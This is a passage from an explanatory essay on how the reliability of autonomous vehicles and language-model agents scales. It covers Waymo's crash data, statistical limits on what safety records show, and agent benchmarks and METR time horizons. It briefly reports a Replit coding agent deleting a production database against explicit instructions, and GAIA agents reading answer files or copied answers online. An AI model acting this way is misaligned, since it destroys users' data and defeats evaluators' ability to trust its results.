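If both variances are 1, then 1,000 demonstrations spread over 10 homes give a variance of 0.101. Collecting 100 times as many demonstrations in those homes lowers it only to about 0.100, but spreading the original 1,000 over 100 homes lowers it to 0.011. A neural network learns much more than a single average, but it has the same problem because another thousand demonstrations in one kitchen add little information about how kitchens differ.

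*Preliminary Investigation into Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) used about 4 million driving demonstrations, totaling more than 30,000 hours and covering 23 types of scenario. Performance followed a power law in the amount of data, but a small increase in long-tail data also improved it significantly. According to Jeon and colleagues, the study found that adding rare scenarios was more effective than adding scenarios at random. This matches Hutter's model, in which collecting each kind of event equally often makes failures fall faster than recording events as they occur.

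Varied data has to include new driving problems, though. Driving datasets consist largely of cars going straight, so 10,000 new scenes may show new streets but few new problems. That may be one reason Jeon and colleagues' own imitation model stopped improving. A network also needs many examples of each type of situation, because one recording of a car running a red light wouldn't teach it how to respond at every speed and distance.

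Cheaper sources of data could supply some of the missing variety. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models on the movements of other road users, but not of the recording car, then tested them on that car. Ten miles of this data helped as much as 2 to 3 miles of demonstration. All the recordings came from Waymo's own vehicles, so it's unclear whether footage from other sources would help as much.

Simulators can also produce rare situations on demand. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a motorway while the surrounding traffic reacts to the simulated taxi. Its real taxis have a separate onboard system that checks each planned path, so their crash rates don't measure the driving model alone. Waymo maintains that simulation can't replace miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because real roads produce situations that may not show up in simulation or under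 human supervision. Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, since it runs a large driverless fleet, but a simulator's designers can only include the kinds of event that they can think of, have recorded or can generate with a model.

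## Robotaxis on public roads: the crash record and the burden of proof

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about a Waymo drive he took around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive went perfectly, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. Eleven years later, he still considered the job far from finished.

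### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the work between a demonstration and a product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and in his experience each further nine takes the same amount of work. He recalls that the team got through two or three nines in five years at Tesla.

Constant work per nine is compatible with a power law as long as compute grows exponentially. Gaining two or three nines in five years means each one took 1.7 to 2.5 years on average. If compute had grown fourfold a year, the formula for years per nine would give a scaling exponent b of 0.7 to 1.0.

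That's far above most measured exponents, which suggests that compute had help. Suppose failures also fall with the amount of data D and with a steady stream of engineering improvements over time t:

failure = a · C^(−b) · D^(−d) · e^(−h·t)

If compute C grows by a factor g each year and data by a factor m, then

nines per year = b·log10(g) + d·log10(m) + h/ln(10)

A team that gains half a nine a year could owe all of it to compute, with g = 4 and b = 0.83. Alternatively, b could be 0.1, with data tripling each year at d = 0.276 and engineering supplying the remaining 60% of the progress. Progress would look equally steady in both cases, so Karpathy's observation can't show how much compute contributed. NOAA's forecasts have the same problem, because everything improved together.

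Fixing problems one at a time wouldn't keep the work per nine constant, though. Karpathy describes "pockets of behavior that need patching", and if those pockets follow Hutter's long tail with α = 1, each nine requires patching ten times as many of them as the last. To keep the work constant, the same amount of work would have to fix about ten times as many pockets with each nine. Larger models, more data or better tools could all make that possible.

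### Waymo's record to June 2026

The best evidence of progress so far comes from Waymo, which by the end of June 2026 had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its safety page compares the crashes on those miles, regardless of fault, with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
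|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes. The intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not for uncertainty in the human crash rates.

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police reports and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Because police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, it also raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

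An 82% reduction puts Waymo about three-quarters of a nine ahead of human drivers, and a 95% reduction about 1.3 nines ahead. The result for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get one in time, so the count could rise.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It started with 1,692 federal crash reports on highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases with a human driving left 736 crashes.

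Most of these were trivial. Three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They kept a crash if at least two of them answered "yes" or "maybe". This left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars operating without a human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, the robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. For injury crashes, the ratio is 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), an 81% reduction.

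Teoh and colleagues' result is closer to Waymo's 82% than their human benchmark is to Waymo's. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo adjusted for unreported crashes and gave more weight to busy streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo because they left out minor complaints of pain. Comparing one study's human rate with the other's Waymo rate could therefore give a badly wrong result.

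The studies also share some weaknesses. Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a robotaxi could beat the average and still crash more often than a careful driver. And 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS count had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain the whole gap, however, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and Waymo's reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is also 82%.

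The numbers don't support automatic emergency braking as the main reason Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the average human-driven car, which is often old. Some critics think it is, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo estimates that such braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Those are only about a quarter of all crashes, so braking would prevent about 12% of the total. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent human-driven models.

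Infobae reports a different criticism from Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations that play down edge cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. This criticism is harder to answer with crash data, because the table leaves out events such as a robotaxi blocking a junction for 20 minutes, which most people would consider a failure.

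### How far the rate can fall

The reduction in injury crashes was 82% after Waymo had driven 170 million miles and still 82% after 271 million. Both figures cover all of Waymo's miles since the service began, so they can hide recent progress.

Subtracting the totals that Waymo published for March 2026 from those for June gives about 27 injury crashes in the newest 50.7 million miles. That is 0.53 per million miles, 25% lower than the 0.71 over all the earlier miles. The human benchmark is also lower for the new miles, at about 3.2 instead of 3.9, probably because Waymo drove more on easier streets. Waymo's rate was therefore 83% below the benchmark on the new miles, compared with 82% on the earlier ones. With only 27 crashes, even the drop in Waymo's own rate could be chance, and the subtraction assumes that Waymo didn't revise its older figures.

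The change is larger in Teoh and colleagues' data, where Waymo's crash rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024, from 1.75 to 1.18 crashes per million miles. At that pace a nine would take almost six years, much longer than Karpathy's nines took at Tesla. The 2023 rate comes from only 16 crashes, so the true pace could be quite different.

The kinds of crash that remain suggest that improving the car's own driving can reduce crashes only so far. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. In Teoh and colleagues' smaller sample of two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, another driver hit the Waymo car from behind 13 times, and the Waymo car hit the one ahead only twice.

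If Waymo eliminated all its injury crashes except the front-to-rear ones, its overall reduction would rise to 91%, just over one nine better than human drivers. Gentler braking might prevent some of the remaining crashes, but no amount of onboard compute can make the driver behind a stopped taxi pay attention.

### Tesla's supervised and unsupervised miles

Tesla has far more miles than Waymo, but a person supervised nearly all of them. Its customers have driven billions of miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers the car while a person watches and takes over when necessary. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin opened in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor the driving, and it had reported more than a dozen crashes to federal regulators by early 2026. Tesla claims 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident.

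Crash rates from supervised driving measure the person and the system together. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its supervisor misses one mistake in 100. Together they crash once every million miles, so the supervised record makes the system look 100 times more reliable than it is alone. Knowing how often supervisors prevented a crash would help, but counting takeovers doesn't show this, because many happen for comfort or out of caution.

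Teoh and colleagues could compare only Waymo with human drivers, because other companies publish little or no mileage data, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Even with that data, a count of all reported robotaxi crashes wouldn't be comparable with police reports of human drivers' crashes until someone removed the trivial crashes from the count.

Tesla's supervised driving provides a rough test of whether mileage alone is enough for reliability. Its fleet has driven more than ten times Waymo's driverless total, while the models in Baniodeh and colleagues' Waymo study were trained on only 5.6 million miles of manual driving. If reliability depended mainly on miles driven, Tesla should have had a large driverless service first.

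We would expect this if the returns to data are low. At the average exponent of 0.276 from earlier robotics studies, ten times the data cuts failures by only 47%, and most supervised miles repeat ordinary driving. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of data volume, because Tesla also relies on cameras, avoids detailed maps and wants its cars to drive almost anywhere, which is a harder problem. Karpathy, who worked at Tesla, thinks its approach is more scalable and expects the future to look more like it. Tesla's mileage may still prove valuable, but so far it hasn't been enough on its own.

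### What a clean record proves

A run of miles without a failure sets an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures happen independently at a rate λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

For Tesla's 380,000 miles, the 3/n upper bound is one incident per 127,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but the record is too short to establish that. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data had one police-reported crash per 246,000 miles, so Tesla's record is compatible with about twice that rate. An average human driver in those cities would have a 21% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash and a 57% chance of covering them without an injury crash.

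Even this assumes that a "notable" incident, Tesla's term, means the same thing as a police-reported crash. The rule also assumes that someone fixed the distance in advance. A clean streak is weaker evidence than the formula suggests if a company announces it while it lasts and would have said nothing had it ended.

RAND, an American research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

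Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost equal RAND's figure, yet Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. One reason is that RAND's figure applies only to a record with no failures. After one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and after two it rises to 6.3/n. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were in a fatal crash about once per 45 million miles, or about six times in the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo could show a statistically significant improvement only if its cars had been in at most one. A fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would typically need about 5 billion miles to show a statistically significant difference, assuming RAND's rate for human drivers.

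If a fleet has had no failures, demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower, or one more nine of reliability, takes ten times as many miles. This holds whatever the value of b, and would hold even if failures fell exponentially with compute.

Software updates make it harder to judge safety from the crash record. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its system, so if an update introduces a fault, the good record of earlier versions will obscure it for a while. Pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research, and Waymo says it evaluates each new version before release through a separate process. Much of the evidence that a version is safe must therefore come from that process when the version has driven few miles.

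### The curse of rarity

Driving systems are also harder to train because dangerous moments are so rare that most driving recordings contain almost no information about them. Liu and Feng (2024) describe this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

Suppose one recorded moment in a million is dangerous, and a training procedure adjusts the model after every 1,000 moments. Only about one adjustment in 1,000 will include a dangerous moment, so the model gets information about danger rarely, and that information is noisy. If p is the share of dangerous moments, the relative error of an estimate based on n recorded moments is about 1/√(p·n). When p falls by a factor of 100, the same precision takes 100 times the data. The problem gets worse as the model drives better, because there are fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

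It differs from the long tail because the kind of event can be common. Cars pull out of side streets every day, but rarely at exactly the distance and speed that make a collision hard to avoid.

Simulation can make dangerous moments more common. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a test car to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and left uneventful stretches out of the training. They report that this sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

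To turn the results back into a real crash rate, the tester gives each simulated crash a weight:

weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

If a crash happens once in 100 million real miles, observing 100 such crashes takes 10 billion miles of ordinary driving. A simulation that makes them 10,000 times as likely needs about a million miles to produce 100, and each then counts as 1/10,000 of a crash when estimating the real rate. This replaces road miles with a modest amount of compute.

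The weights are only as accurate as the model of real traffic, though. If human drivers brake late twice as often as they do in that model, the estimated rate of crashes caused by late braking will be half the true rate. The estimate also leaves out any events that the simulator can't produce.

### What bought the reliability

Waymo credits compute with only part of its progress. It says that it replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, which benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. It also credits radar and lidar, detailed maps, an independent check of every planned path, and simulation. An automated critic reviews driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases.

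No one has published the crash rate of a Waymo car without its lidar or its maps, so we can't tell how much each affects the crash rate. Some sensors and maps do reduce errors that more compute can't, because they give the car information it would otherwise lack. Radar does this in fog, and a map shows the layout of a junction that the car can't yet see.

Limiting the service area may be the easiest way to reduce failures. If 5% of a city's streets account for half of the taxi's failures, the company can halve the failures by avoiding those streets. At b = 0.1, the same improvement would take about 1,000 times the compute. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets because its freeway mileage is still small, and Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. So the record doesn't show how the system would do on every road. In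 IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, similarly calls the cars safer "on a limited scale".

People can also help Waymo cars remotely in confusing situations. The company says remote assistance has been part of the design from the start and is one reason it could expand safely. Karpathy suspects that people are more involved than passengers realise, and says that in some sense the industry has moved the driver out of sight. He also says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. Remote help can turn what would have been a crash into a short delay, so the crash record measures the reliability of the whole service, not just the trained model.

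### New cities and unusual days

Expanding to new cities tests how much of this reliability carries over to new conditions, but early results from a new city, good or bad, can easily be noise. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Austin was the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers, by 3%, a figure based on two crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark.

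Crash rates in Austin didn't show that Waymo cars were illegally passing stopped school buses. The city's school district reported the problem, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 to fix it. The failure was systematic, so it can recur whenever the same situation does. The cars might pass hundreds of buses without hitting a child, so a crash count would take a long time to reveal the danger. Federal investigators are also examining a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

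Later that December, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker, and so many requests came in at once that the answers were slow. A calculation that treats failures as independent would not account for such a surge. If each car has a 1% chance of needing help at any moment, a fleet of 1,000 needs about ten helpers on an ordinary day, but hundreds of cars may need help at once when the lights go out across a city.

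The crash record includes little driving in snow. Waymo notes that the five cities in its data get no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rates nor the human benchmark covers those conditions. Its 271 million miles therefore don't show how often its taxis would crash in snow. By the 3/n rule, even 2 million miles in snow without an injury crash would show only that the rate of such crashes was below 1.5 per million miles, which is more than twice the 0.67 that Waymo has recorded in its present cities.

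## Language-model agents: success rates and consistency across releases

Language-model agents work with tools such as a web browser or a database. Nobody publishes a record of their failures comparable to the crashes per million miles that Waymo publishes, so most of the evidence comes from tests. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses that failure as one of its examples to explain why a high average score isn't enough.

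Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models in the first version of their paper, in February 2026, and 15 in the final version. The 15 models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The paper uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

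Each agent attempted every task five times. It then attempted the same tasks with reworded instructions, with tools that sometimes returned errors, and with harmless format changes, such as dates written in another style.

### What the scores measure

Rabanser and colleagues use the word "reliability" in an unusual way. They use "accuracy", the share of tasks an agent completes, for how rarely it fails. Their reliability score describes the agent's failures: whether they recur, whether small changes cause more of them, and whether the agent can tell when it has failed. The score is the average of three parts.

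Consistency is about repeated runs. If p is the share of an agent's five runs that succeed on a task, then

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)^2

averaged over all tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The consistency part also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money.

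Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1.

Predictability compares an agent's results with its confidence, which it states on a scale from 0 to 100 after each task. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and always states 80 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure.

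They report safety separately so that averaging doesn't hide a few serious violations. Another language model checks the record of each run for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

The consistency formula in the February version mistakenly gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed. The reported outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75% are therefore the shares of tasks on which an agent's five runs all had the same result. The researchers' dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, uses the corrected formula and includes newer models, and its scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

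### Accuracy rose faster than the reliability score

On GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and the reliability score by only 0.03, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The software vendor causaLens reports these slopes in *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, its summary of the February version, so they predate the corrected formula and the newest models. The final version shows its trends only in charts, but Rabanser and colleagues also conclude from them that 24 months of large gains in accuracy brought small gains in reliability.

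The sevenfold gap overstates the difference because the reliability score had less room to rise. On the dashboard, which combines both benchmarks, the least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability score of 0.69, while the most accurate completes 80.0% and scores 0.85. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and the least accurate agent already had 0.92 for it, so perfect robustness would have raised that agent's reliability score by less than 0.03.

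A fairer measure is the factor by which each shortfall shrank. Between those two agents, the share of failed tasks fell from 83.3% to 20.0%, a factor of 4.2, while the gap between the reliability score and 1 fell from 0.31 to 0.15, a factor of 2.1. By this measure, reliability improved about half as fast as accuracy, rather than a seventh as fast.

Outcome consistency is hard to interpret as a sign of progress because an agent that nearly always fails is also consistent. The same two agents have similar scores, 0.80 for the least accurate and 0.85 for the most accurate. Consistent failure probably explains part of the finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another cause, that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

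Consistency also helps distinguish chance failures from systematic ones. If the most accurate agent had an 80% chance of success on every task, its expected consistency over five runs would be about 0.49. It actually scored 0.85, which means that its runs disagreed on only 16% to 23% of tasks. On the rest, it either always succeeded or always failed. If it succeeded four times in five on the tasks with mixed results, about three-quarters of its failures came from tasks it never completed, and running those tasks again would not help.

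### Customer service and the open web

The reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The newest models Princeton added, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate on GAIA than their predecessors but no more reliable.

Rabanser and colleagues think the structure of the tasks may explain this. A customer-service agent has a fixed set of tools, and each action changes the database in a known way. An agent on the open web can choose among countless searches, and a slightly different reading of the question can lead it to take completely different steps. If that's right, good results on controlled tasks are weak evidence of how well an agent will do on open-ended ones. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how the researchers ran them, so structure may not be the only cause.

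Both benchmarks needed repairs. An audit of the software that runs agents on GAIA found that the agents could open a file containing the answers, that file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and that some agents went straight to websites with copies of the answers. Princeton fixed these problems for the final version. On τ-bench, leaving out the faulty tasks raised accuracy and improved calibration, because errors in the answer key had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, which made confident agents look overconfident.

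Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at identifying failed tasks. The dashboard's most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its stated confidence would give almost no help to a company that wanted a person to check only the doubtful cases.

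### Reworded instructions and scores near the ceiling

Most agents handle tool errors and renamed database fields well, but they often do less well when a user rewords a request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gives the example of a customer who writes "please end my plan" instead of asking to cancel a subscription.

When instructions changed in this way, most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. In Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, a table of scores for each agent, one agent's accuracy fell from 29.9% to about 21%, or 70% of its original level. A much stronger agent kept 94% of its original 74.7% accuracy.

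The scores for tool errors and format changes cluster near 1.00, so Rabanser and colleagues call them largely saturated. They add that their tests cover only a few of the disruptions that agents meet in practice. The scores are also ratios of accuracies, so a score near 1.00 can hide a large relative increase in failures when an agent is already very reliable. If an agent with a robustness score of 0.98 normally completes 75% of tasks, its failure rate rises only slightly, from 25% to 26.5%. If it normally completes 99%, failures rise from 1% to 3%. At 99.9%, they rise from 0.1% to 2.1%, and the agent loses more than one of its three nines.

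The agents in the study were far from that level. The best completed 80% of tasks, which is below the first nine (90%). The results therefore show how agents improve when they fail often, but not how quickly they would go from 99% to 99.9%. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the February version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, as Karpathy found with each nine at Tesla. They think unsupervised, high-stakes work needs three to five nines and doubt that current agents are on track for that, though they call their findings tentative.

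### Other tests of newer agents

*Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, a study by Toloka, which sells data and evaluations, covers 18 models on office tasks in seven fields. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, succeeded in all five runs on 52% of tasks. If every task were equally hard, that would imply 88% success per run, since 0.88^5 is about 0.52. If the agent always completed some tasks and never completed the rest, its success per run would be 52%. The true average lies between the two, so the five-run score and the average success rate per run aren't interchangeable.

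Safety has improved too, but serious violations still happen. *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay on the Princeton study, reports from the study's charts that GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12%. A language model rated the severity and may have misjudged some violations. Wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation on τ-bench.

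The Princeton researchers list further limits of their work. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different scaffold might give different results. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, although they made it before running the experiments. They also turned off the random sampling of words where the models allowed it, which could make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

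### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of task they can complete, where length is the time the task takes a person, not the agent. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts as they attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

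The curve can be written as

success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^s)

where t is the length of the task, H the 50% horizon and s the steepness. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which means that each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), or 0.55. In this formula, s is then 0.6/ln 2, or 0.87.

For 80% success, (t/H)^0.87 has to equal 1/4, so t is about 0.2 × H. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, also found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. The table shows four models. tdo (2025) collected METR's figures for the first two in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform*.

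| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h or more | 3 h 06 min | 0.19 or less |

The first three models were tested on METR's original set of tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview was tested on a newer, larger set. An agent that succeeds at half of five-hour tasks may succeed 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than half an hour.

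### A half-life and what uneven tasks do to it

Ord's constant-hazard model, in which the risk of failure stays the same throughout a task, predicts a smaller difference. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he compares an agent to a radioactive atom, with a success rate of

success = 2^(−t/H)

where the 50% horizon H is the half-life.

Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

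t = H × log2(1/success)

The formula log2(1/p) predicts the ratio of a language model's time horizon at success rate p to its 50% horizon. This ratio is 0.32 at 80% success and 0.0145, or 1/69, at 99%. All four language models in the table have measured ratios below 0.32 at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predicted 80% horizon is 93 minutes, more than three times the measured 27 minutes.

Uneven difficulty can explain this even if the hazard rate is constant within each task. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its 50% horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near 50%, but few individual tasks had a success rate close to that.

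This matters for repeated use. If every task were a coin flip, the agent would complete about 3% of them five times in a row. If a third of tasks always succeeded, a third were coin flips and a third always failed, it would complete about 34% five times in a row.

To see the effect on the horizons, suppose each task has its own constant hazard rate, and that the rates vary between tasks according to a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't be negative. The average success rate is then

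success = (1 + t/c)^(−a)

where c sets the scale and a smaller a means more uneven tasks. With a = 1/2, success is 50% when t/c is 3 and 80% when t/c is 0.5625, so the 80% horizon is 0.19 times the 50% one.

| Difficulty of tasks of the same length | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon | 99% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (Ord's original model) | 0.32 | 1/69 |
| Uneven, a = 1 | 0.25 | 1/99 |
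| More uneven, a = 1/2 | 0.19 | 1/148 |
| Very uneven, a = 1/4 | 0.10 | 1/366 |

The third row is close to the ratio for GPT-5, and the last row is close to the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5. Hard tasks pull average success below 80% even at short lengths, and easy tasks keep it from falling sharply at long lengths, so the average curve is flatter than the curve for any single task.

A hazard that falls during each task would flatten the curve in the same way. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

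success = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

With k = 1 the hazard is constant, and with k below 1 it declines. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord was persuaded that the hazard declines because k was significantly below 1 for every model, at around 0.6. But Zhao showed that a falling hazard and a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve of success against task length.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

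METR's curve fits the data only slightly better than the Weibull curve, but their predictions for very short tasks differ greatly. The table extends each curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5 h 9 min | 14 min |
| METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 | 3 h 14 min | 5 min |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 2 h 25 min | 50 seconds |

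At an 80% success rate, the horizons from the last two curves differ by a third. At 99%, they differ by a factor of almost six with these average slopes, and by a factor of 20 in an example Ord gives from the fitted curves. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve but concludes that the horizon at 99%, the success rate much useful work would require, is deeply uncertain.

More data of the current kind won't settle this. METR explains that measuring 99% success would take many more tasks, and very short ones, which are hard to design and to time people on. Broken tasks would also limit scores. If 1% of tasks had a faulty answer key, no agent could score above 99% at any task length.

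All three curves assume that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. If some of an agent's failures are unrelated to task length, such as misreading a certain kind of request, its success rate may stay below 99% on even the shortest tasks.

### How fast the horizons have grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that the 80% horizon followed a similar trend. METR therefore expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace.

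The two trends can still diverge for a while. Between the releases of o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, about seven months apart in 2025, the 50% horizon on the original tasks grew 3.1-fold, which is a doubling every four and a half months. The 80% horizon grew from 20 to 27 minutes, a rate at which it would double in about 17 months.

This comparison uses the same set of tasks, but very few of them. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where much of the progress in 2025 took place. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is almost seven times that of Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the lag was temporary or partly noise. However, the two horizons were measured on different task sets, so they can't be used to calculate a clean growth rate.

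Newer estimates of the overall trend show faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the larger task set, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to companies using a larger share of their compute for reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of total compute.

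On METR's curve, a model with horizon H fails a much shorter task of length t at a rate of roughly (t/H)^0.87. Adding a nine of reliability on that task, which means cutting failures tenfold, therefore requires H to grow by a factor of 10^(1/0.87), or about 14. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape as the horizon grows. Ord found this to be roughly true of the Weibull fits, whose shape parameter k hardly changed over the years.

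| Curve | Growth in horizon for one nine on a fixed task | Time if horizons double every 7 months | Time if horizons grow tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, equal or uneven tasks | 10 times | 23 months | 12 months |
| METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 | 14 times | 27 months | 14 months |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 46 times | 39 months | 20 months |

If these trends held, an agent would gain a nine of reliability on a short task every one to three years. That isn't slow, and it's in the same range as Karpathy's figure for Tesla. But the calculation assumes that the failure rate can keep falling toward zero, and it extends curves fitted mostly to much lower success rates.

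### Measurements in 2026

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so it gives only a lower limit for Claude Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) released the larger task set in January, it acknowledged that even this set had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't complete.

With so few failures left, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

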